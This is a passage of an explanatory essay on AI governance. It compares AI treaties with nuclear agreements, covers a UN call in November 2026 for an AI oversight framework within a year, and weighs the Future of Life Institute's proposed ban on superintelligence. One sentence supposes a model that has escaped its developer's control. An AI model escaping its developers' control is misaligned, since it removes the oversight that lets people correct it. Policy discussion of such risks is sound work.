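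The nuclear example also shows how slowly international agreements can develop. Governments founded the atomic agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years later. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be very fast for a treaty, but the framework could still come after the first AGI-level systems if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so he will not be in office to press for it.

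A framework agreed that quickly would probably contain only modest duties, such as reporting serious incidents and sharing test results. Those would still be worth having. Even without first agreeing on who may release which models, Chinese and American officials could warn each other about a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Some people would rather halt the development of superintelligence than regulate it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The proposed ban amounts to an approval rule for a whole technology, with refusal as the default. Because it covers development, it would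 also address internal deployment, which a rule requiring approval only before release would miss.

But the statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. An AGI-level system that only matched skilled people would still be legal, and its developer could use it to work on a more capable one. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from banned research inside the same laboratory. Any country that suspected another of cheating would also have a strong reason to restart its own programme, so a ban would need at least as much inspection as Belfield's agency would. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how many countries would have to join before a ban took effect.
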